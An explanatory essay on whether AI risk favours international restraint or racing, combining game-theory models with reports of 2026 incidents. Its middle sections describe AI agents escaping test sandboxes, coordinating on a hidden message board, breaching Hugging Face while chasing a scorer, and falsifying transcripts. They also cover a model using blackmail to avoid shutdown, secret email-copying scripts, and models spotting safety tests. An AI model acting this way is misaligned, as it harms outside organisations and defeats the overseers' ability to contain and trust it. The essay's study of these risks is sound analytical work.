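The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have without Covid. Peru had one of the highest death rates in the world. New Zealand closed its borders early and had fewer deaths than expected without a pandemic. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a vaccine, but only about one in ten had in the poorest countries. An engineered virus might spread faster or kill more of the people it infected, but a country's losses would still depend on how soon it noticed the outbreak, how well its hospitals coped and how quickly it could get a vaccine.

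Rich countries may be more exposed to an attack on computer networks because they depend more on those networks. Swedes use cash for only about one in ten purchases in shops, so a week without electronic payments would leave many of them struggling to buy food. In a country where most people still pay in cash, markets could stay open. But Sweden has more engineers and money to repair the damage.

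A country's risk also depends on its defences. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) reports Hinton's warning that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Perfect safety is therefore unlikely, but some defenders can still be less vulnerable than others. If two countries each face 1,000 independent attacks, one with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attack has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one break-in, while one with a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attack has just under a 10 per cent chance.

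A government that expects to suffer less will usually spend less on prevention. It may also compare its losses with its rival's. If a pandemic shrank one country's economy by 5 per cent and its rival's by 15 per cent, the first country would be poorer but stronger relative to its rival. Hinton's argument that common interests lead to cooperation depends on governments caring more about their own losses than about how those losses compare with a rival's. This is most likely to be true of a loss of control that killed everyone, because no country would then gain on its rival.

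### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton University, doubt that there will be such a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, because after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products and people have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories to suit the motors, which took about forty years.

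Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger depends on how much power people give an AI system as well as on how intelligent it is. A company can restrict a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. They also expect a system that pursued its goals recklessly to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. As for misuse, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether it is for honest marketing or fraud. They would therefore put more of the defence outside the model, such as in email filters, and they point out that AI can help defenders find and repair software flaws.

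If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the users of AI matter more than its builders, and most of the harm would be local. A country could protect itself largely through its own regulators, banks and hospitals, without persuading a rival to stop building AI. Being first to build advanced AI would also matter less, since the benefits would depend on how well a country used it. But some dangers in the table would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power seriously. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it does not address the weapons on which Hinton thinks governments are most opposed to each other.

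Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has different grounds for doubt. According to the interviewer in Digital Watch's transcript, LeCun thought that language models could not plan, lacked a model of the world, and would turn against people only if someone designed bad intentions into them. Hinton replied that the models were improving in all these respects. He said that one had already used blackmail in a staged test to stop an engineer from switching it off, although nobody had trained it to do that. He admitted that his estimates of the odds of catastrophe were gut feelings.

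In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay, explaining that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several forecasters who expect superintelligence much sooner. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should not let today's AI control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed a system as capable as people at almost everything. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when that will happen.

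Since then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, as Egan reports. This counts against relying on people to use AI carefully, because the harm came during testing. But the damage was limited, and the companies discovered the problem before anything worse happened, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

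### Bargaining when the same technology serves both purposes

If AI poses several dangers, governments can cooperate on some while they compete over others. To make this possible, Hinton suggests that each country set up a research institute with access to its most capable AI. The institutes would test methods of making AI not want to take over, then tell each other which ones worked, without revealing how the AI worked. He thinks this is possible because making AI safe is more or less a separate problem from making it smarter.

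The two problems have not always been separate. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings to train language models to follow instructions, a method that came partly from alignment research. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and this training to those of a model more than 100 times as large without it. The same approach soon helped make ChatGPT popular, and it might be just as useful to a rival's army.

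Hinton's favourite approach might help a rival's army less. GZERO Media (2025) describes his hope of giving AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people. An army would get little use from an AI that refused to hurt anyone, but that would also give the army good reason not to adopt the method. An AI could also care more about the people of one country than those of another. Hinton says human values conflict, and he compares aligning AI with all of them to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles.

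Limits on building AI are even harder to confine to one danger. A nuclear warhead has few peaceful uses, but the chips that could train a superintelligence can also train models that design medicines or steer drones. Hinton told One Decision that nobody could monitor what another country was developing without access to all its servers, and that no country would allow this because the inspectors would see everything. Inspectors looking for signs of a shared danger might also find military secrets.

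A government can also use a rival's concern about a shared danger to gain an advantage elsewhere. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy and China, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Beijing knows Washington wants more talks. Beijing can therefore use the talks as a bargaining chip and refuse to meet when it is angry about something else.

Suppose a limit on new models would be worth 10 points to each of two countries, because it would make a loss of control less likely. It would also freeze the military balance, which would be worth 5 points to the leading country and minus 12 to its rival, which could no longer catch up. The leader would gain 15 points overall and the rival would lose 2, so the rival would refuse, even though both countries fear a loss of control equally. The leader could change the rival's mind by offering it something worth more than 2 points, such as advanced chips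 for its hospitals and factories, but the rival might use those chips to improve its drones.

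## Whether a loss of control would cross borders, and whether it depends on the builder

How much a government would give up for a limit on AI depends partly on how far a loss of control would spread. If the damage stayed in the country where it began, other countries would have little reason to give anything up to prevent it. Who should build the AI depends on whether careful developers could avoid a loss of control. Until 2026, people argued about both points with very little to observe. Then AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, began to break out of the computers where developers were testing them.

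### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. An agent passes an exercise by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are supposed to cut them off from the outside world, and gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved. Some of the exercises had no solution.

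Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software store. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, examine what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

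The agents could already work out the flags from public information. In their messages, however, they treated this as not enough because, according to a published description of the test, a scorer would also check how an agent had found its flag. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

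Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days earlier without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

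This is good evidence for intent-independence, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead anyway. However, OpenAI had told the agents to break into software and had lowered their safeguards, so the attack is weaker evidence of how agents behave when someone asks them to book flights or write reports.

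The outside inquiry also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they call these agents "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the published report, although Wijk and his colleagues explain where it did so and stand by their conclusions.

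### How far the effects have spread

Other developers have had similar incidents. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents left a test and reached the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Google has also disclosed a breach. In another incident, an agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, which affected a government that was not developing the AI. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents by the time it called for independent investigations, but that total includes agents that faked results or disobeyed their users without escaping.

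The person running an agent that escapes control doesn't have to work for a large developer. WorkOS, which supplies software to other developers, found in October that someone had copied customer records from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher then came forward and said an agent he was testing had escaped its sandbox. WorkOS listed four gaps in its security that had let the agent in.

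These cases show that an AI agent can harm outsiders, including people in another country, without anyone ordering it to, but they fall far short of showing that it could harm every country. The attack on Hugging Face did not affect OpenAI's customers or interrupt its products, and the agents ran on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

Whether July's events count as a loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of "significant loss of control events" at a conference in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*. July's events fit the description that the UN's scientific panel on AI adopted in September, under which people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, because OpenAI could not constrain agents whose activities it had not understood. The *International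 AI Safety Report 2026*, written with the help of more than 100 experts and advisers nominated by 29 countries, uses a much stricter definition, which July's events did not meet because OpenAI regained control within days of noticing.

The report gives three conditions for a loss of control on that scale:

- The system must be capable of undermining human control.
- It must have a tendency to use that capability harmfully.
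- People must deploy it somewhere with enough access to do damage.

It concluded in February that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and failed in basic ways. Some experts it cites consider a loss of control implausible, while others take the risk of human extinction seriously. The finding about long tasks already looks dated, because in July hundreds of agents divided up the work and kept at it for days. OpenAI's security team wiped out an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software store early that month, but agents had created a new board by 8 July.

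The report's doubts about survival have held up better. A system that nobody could stop would need somewhere to run after its developer cut it off. In February, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of nearly 90 office computers with 16 gigabytes each. A runaway model of that size would probably need a data centre, where somebody might notice it and shut it down. This protection would weaken if smaller models became as capable, or if a data centre's owner wanted to keep the system running.

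Amodei has warned of a takeover of the internet, which would spread much further. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he thinks the resulting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a botnet would affect almost every country, but the damage would be less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output, which is far from extinction. A government could consider that damage terrible and still think winning the race was worth it.

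It may also be hard to tell when an escape has happened. In November, failures disrupted Microsoft, the US aviation authority and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence was responsible, though he said he was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

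### Would a more careful builder be safer?

OpenAI had chances to prevent the attack. The first message from one agent to others appeared on 12 May, and a team inside the company saw agents using the message board and the internet later that month. The managers who handled the security incident in early July did not know how significant this activity was, and they let the tests resume after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A developer with better monitoring, or better communication between its teams, might have stopped the agents in May. That counts against the claim that every builder is equally likely to lose control.

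The causes OpenAI found in training are less specific to OpenAI. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training reinforced this because it sometimes worked. OpenAI also thinks agents learned to send forbidden messages because it had trained them to cooperate on other tasks. Any developer that rewards success and trains agents to work together could run into the same problems. How serious they become depends on how well the developer checks which behaviour it is rewarding.

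Precautions can also have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all traced certain escapes to a mistake by the same testing contractor, Irregular. Those cases are therefore weaker evidence that no developer can keep its agents under control than separate failures at each company would be. Nobody can rank the companies by counting the incidents they disclose, because a company that looks harder and publishes more will seem more dangerous.

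A fair comparison would give each developer's agents the same tasks in the same sandbox, and it would still need many trials. In one study, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8 per cent. Even if a second developer's agents did so twice as often, in 20 of 122 runs, the difference would barely stand out from chance. A handful of known escapes is therefore unlikely to show which developer is safest.

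Even if some developers are much safer than others, their care may not protect anyone from the careless ones. Suppose four companies each build a superintelligence. One has a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the other three have a 20 per cent chance each, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is about 51 per cent. If the most careful company became perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to about 49 per cent. If it instead taught the other three to match its 5 per cent, the chance would fall to about 19 per cent. A difference between builders can therefore be a reason to share safety methods as well as to favour the safest builder.

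A builder's care might also matter less as AI becomes more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay in test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent escapes. If agents' ability to escape grows faster than anyone's ability to contain them, the difference in risk between careful and careless builders will shrink.

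### American and Chinese models

The most widely published comparisons of American and Chinese models are about misuse, and they show a large difference. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, tried a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 then complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The department has an interest in making American models look better, but others have found weak safeguards too.

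In *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released without a safety evaluation. Its knowledge in areas such as biology and chemistry was similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused far fewer dangerous requests. British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of its successor, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026). According to Forkast, they found that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it helped with them "without pushback".

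A model that obeys a criminal has weak safeguards, but people have not lost control of it in the sense that matters here, because it is doing what its user wants. And a model that refuses to explain how to make a virus might still break into a company's servers to improve its score on a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company whose public models refuse many dangerous requests. Refusal rates therefore do not show that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

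The two problems overlap when an owner loses control of an agent because it follows an outsider's instructions. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Releasing a model's weights makes escapes harder to reverse. OpenAI could quarantine the model that had driven the attack on Hugging Face, but Moonshot cannot recall copies of Kimi K3 that other people have downloaded. This difficulty comes from how a company releases its model rather than from the company's nationality, since American companies have released open models too.

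There is less evidence about the tendency to escape. Yong and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 had a worrying ability to sabotage tasks and a tendency to copy itself, but showed no sign of long-term malicious goals. Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier Security, an American research firm, said the model used a configuration mistake in the sandbox to reach the internet, where it found the answer to its exercise. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that Moonshot, the model's developer, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

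The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, groups Moonshot's case with those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, did not break into anyone else's systems. Engadget points out a difference that makes the Chinese case look worse: Kimi K3 was already available to the public, while the American companies were testing unreleased models or had deliberately lowered the safeguards. These differences don't clearly favor either country. A less capable model may also cause less trouble because it can do less. In the British and American tests of simulated attacks, another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 on average, while American models reached step 28.5.

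Tests of any of these models may be too reassuring. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found several Chinese models could recognise a safety test and change their answers. The rates ranged from 17 to 60 per cent. American models can also recognise tests, so the finding casts doubt on the comparisons without favouring either country.

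Some American developers, but not all, are rated relatively well for their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including the American companies Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which helps those that are open about their work. Despite OpenAI's relatively good grade, its agents escaped seven months later.

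Developers in both countries know many of the same alignment methods. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences, and in 2022 Anthropic described how a model could criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Anyone can read these papers. Ideas about what to test also spread between countries. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether models deceive strategically, copy themselves or go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

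Companies share less about how they apply the methods. A developer's training data, monitoring software and list of failed experiments may matter more than the methods it publishes. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed the outside investigators to print only thirty excerpts from its agents' reasoning. Builders in different countries should face similar odds of losing control if safety depends mostly on published methods, but the odds may differ if it depends on unpublished experience. A company could narrow that gap by publishing more.

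### What AI researchers expect

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. Different groups answered different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
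|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The survey's results are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that the true probability is 5 or 10 per cent.

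People with a record of accurate forecasts have been less worried than specialists in AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, these "superforecasters" gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the specialists gave 3 per cent. The groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates did not move much closer together. Superforecasters are good at predicting events over a year or two, but nobody yet knows how well that skill applies to a disaster without precedent.

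Part of the disagreement may come from how much people know about the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the tendency to seek control that Hinton described to PBS. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may read more about them.

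All three surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face. Their questions were also about the risk to humanity as a whole, and those described here don't cover whether that risk depends on who builds the AI. A researcher could give a 10 per cent chance of extinction because every developer has a 10 per cent chance of failing, or because a reckless developer might build it first. Governments would need very different policies in those two cases.

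### Evidence that would change the answer

On whether a loss of control would cross borders, the most alarming discovery would be an AI system that kept running after its developer tried to shut it down, and that recovered in one country when people removed it from another. That would support the view that every country loses, especially if it happened during ordinary work with normal safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology would look stronger if a system much more capable than July's escaped and local security teams contained it within hours.

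One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. If that is right, governments may have to decide before they see clearer evidence of whether a loss of control would cross borders.

Researchers could learn more about whether the risk depends on the builder without waiting for a disaster. They could run several hundred identical trials on models from each leading company, count unauthorised actions separately from harmful answers, and repeat the trials as the models improved. If one company's agents stayed within their limits far more reliably, and its advantage held steady or grew with each generation, the case for wanting a particular builder to come first would be stronger. If the advantage shrank as the models became more capable, it would be harder to trust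 any builder. Researchers would also need to know why the safer agents behaved better, because if rivals could copy the method, the safer company would have little reason to race ahead.

American and Chinese developers would both have to take part, and the planned incident channel between their governments would not by itself give testers access to unreleased models. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents. Testers will be able to examine the open models without needing their developers' consent.

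## When a shared catastrophe makes restraint the better choice

Better tests could show how likely each developer is to lose control of its AI. A government deciding whether to race would also have to weigh the harm from a loss of control against the benefit of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accounted for catastrophe by lowering the scores they gave to racing. If we instead count catastrophe as a separate harm, we can calculate how bad it must be before a purely self-interested government would hold back.

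### How bad the catastrophe has to be

In an example with invented numbers, two states can each hold back or race to build a superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses C points. Otherwise, the racer gets 10 points and its rival loses 5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 2.5 points on average.

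| A state's choice | Average score if the rival holds back | Average score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −4 − 0.2C |
| Race | 8 − 0.2C | 1.75 − 0.3C |

If the rival holds back, restraint scores 3 points, and racing scores more than that only while C, the cost of catastrophe, is below 25. If the rival races, racing too raises a state's score by 5.75 points before the cost of catastrophe is counted, but makes catastrophe 10 percentage points more likely. Holding back is therefore better once a tenth of C exceeds 5.75, or C exceeds 57.5. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 25 and a stag hunt when it is between 25 and 57.5. Above 57.5, each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

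A C of 25 means the catastrophe is two and a half times as bad as winning is good. Most people would put human extinction far above 57.5 on this scale, but a botnet that did a few hundred billion dollars of damage might fall below 25.

In the stag hunt, a worse catastrophe also reduces the trust each state needs. At a C of 30, a state should hold back only if it is at least 73 per cent sure that its rival will. That threshold falls to 37 per cent at a C of 40 and 13 per cent at a C of 50. Katzke and Futerman in effect describe this middle range when they call the race a trust dilemma.

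When C is above 57.5, restraint is the better response to a rival that races, but the expected result is still bad. If C is 60, a state that holds back can expect −16 points and one that races −16.25. The state that holds back has probably let its rival win, and it still faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In his model, powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first worsen the rivalry, but adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

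### How much care a race leaves

States and companies can take some precautions and skip others. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of this choice that later researchers treat as their starting point. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

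The model measures "enmity" by how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each settles on this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

safety level = importance of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The importance of capability is the widest possible gap in skill between two teams. If that gap is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the risk is 80 per cent. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness.

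Knowledge can also increase the risk, which rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two teams learn their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take fewer safety precautions.

Armstrong and his colleagues' model can represent a catastrophe far worse than defeat, even though it fixes the value of a disaster at 0, because enmity measures how bad a rival's success is relative to a disaster. If a disaster is twice as bad as a rival's success, each measured against one's own success, enmity is 0.5. In the two-team example, both teams then take every precaution. The original model therefore already implied that a bad enough catastrophe could make rivals careful without any agreement between them.

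### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In the two-state example, holding back can be the better choice against a racing rival only because a second racer raises the risk from 20 to 30 per cent. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, holding back would be worth −4 − 0.2C and racing 2 − 0.2C. Racing would be 6 points better however large C was, because holding back would give up the chance at the prize without reducing the risk.

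The size of the catastrophe, C, would still matter to a state that was unsure what its rival would do. When C is 40, the state should hold back if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will too. When C is 1,000, a 3 per cent chance that its rival will hold back is enough. But if each state is certain that the other will race, both will race however large C is.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, assume that the risk works this way. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. If either accelerates, both pay the same cost, and a second country accelerating adds nothing to it. Joint restraint is stable if

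shared cost > (0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second)

where x is the chance that a country developing at normal speed beats one that accelerates. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and x is 0.3, the shared cost has to exceed 16. That is much less than the 80 points between first and second place, because accelerating only improves a country's odds from 50 to 70 per cent. The cost is an average, however. If acceleration brought a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe itself would have to cost more than 160.

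Below the threshold, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, joint restraint becomes stable, but so does a joint race, and no shared loss is large enough to rule out the race. Abraham and her colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result. Joint restraint is stable above a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and above a 1 per cent chance if doom is 99 times as bad. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI matters. In the comments, the author accepts that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, restraint could become the best choice whatever the rival did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared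 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also counts only the first AGI, because its game ends when one player deploys.

A second racer would probably add to the danger, because it would hurry the leader and its own project could also fail. Two independent 20 per cent risks combine to 36 per cent. With that figure in the two-state example, restraint is best whatever the rival does once C exceeds 35.

Even after a joint pause, nearly all the remaining risk can come from the second project to reach superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. With its illustrative numbers, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A two-year joint pause for safety research cuts this to 7 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger from both projects, for example by stopping the other one. If the follower also finishes,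 the chance is still 79 per cent, even with the pause.

A second racer can also add more danger than the first. In another of Gan's examples, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if nobody races, 20 per cent if one country does and 40 per cent if both do. He chooses the other values so that the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If each country valued its survival several times as highly, it would want to race only if the other held back. Game theorists call this chicken. Each country then gains by convincing the other that it will never slow down, just as Schelling's army shows that it cannot retreat by burning the bridge behind it. Each would hold back regardless of what the other did only if it valued survival more highly still.

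### Leaders, laggards and four worlds

The examples so far treat the two states as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one of them be ahead. Their paper, a preprint that has not been through peer review, asks when self-interest would lead a state to pause. Four quantities matter:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage (W), which is 0 if losing safely is as good as winning and 1 if the winner takes everything
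- the cost of losing control, measured in units of one safe win
- technological uncertainty (σ), which determines how much a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins

A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses and still wins has none. The paper's appendix gives the cost at which each state should pause. If the rival also pauses, it is

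cost ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

and if the rival races, it is

cost ≥ ((1 − r)W ÷ r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

where r is the 15 per cent risk and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1).

| Lowest cost at which | Even race | Frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning |
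|---|---|---|
| the frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| the laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| the frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| the laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.8 |

In an even race, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6, which Roussel and his colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in the case they call Trust, the race is a stag hunt, so each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. Pausing can be the best choice even against a racing rival because a second racer slightly raises the risk of catastrophe here. A lone racer wins about 82 per cent of the time, which puts the risk at about 12 per cent, and the risk rises to 15 per cent when both race.

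A large lead produces a fourth world, Subversion. If the frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it pauses once the cost is above 1, even if the laggard races. The laggard races until the cost reaches 3.7, because racing against a paused frontrunner raises its chance of winning from 10 to about 33 per cent. Above 3.7, the laggard also prefers to pause, since it can count on the frontrunner to do the same.

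This gives some support to people who want a comfortable lead for safety's sake. With such a lead, joint restraint is the only stable outcome once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 3.7, compared with 8.9 in an even race. But the laggard is the obstacle, so a frontrunner that wanted a pause would have to persuade the laggard that the danger was serious or that losing would be bearable. Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, perhaps through a promise to share the benefits, reduces the two thresholds in an even race from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9.

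Doubling the uncertainty lowers them further, to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and his colleagues interpret the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so uncertainty works more like luck in the race. A state gains less by cutting corners when luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner.

The 15 per cent risk is also less firmly based than the precise thresholds make it seem. It is a judgement informed by surveys, including one in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The assumed risk also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so lowering it to 5 per cent reduces both the danger and the advantage of ignoring it. Joint restraint in an even race then becomes stable only at a cost of 2.9, but pausing becomes the best choice whatever the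 rival does at a cost of 5.2, which is lower than before.

Even if both states pause in this model, one of them eventually builds a superintelligence safely and wins, and in a winner-takes-all race the other loses everything. Abraham and her colleagues likewise assume that somebody builds AGI. In both models restraint means slower and safer development, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back may still fear defeat. A permanent ban that worked would remove that fear, as joint restraint does in the two-state example.

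### Restraint over time

Because a race lasts for years, Abraham and her colleagues add a version of the game in which countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In this version, restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive soon. Suppose the advantage from accelerating exceeds the shared loss by 6 points, which would make a one-off game a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable if normal development earns at least 0.7 points more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, normal development has to earn at least 6 points more per round.

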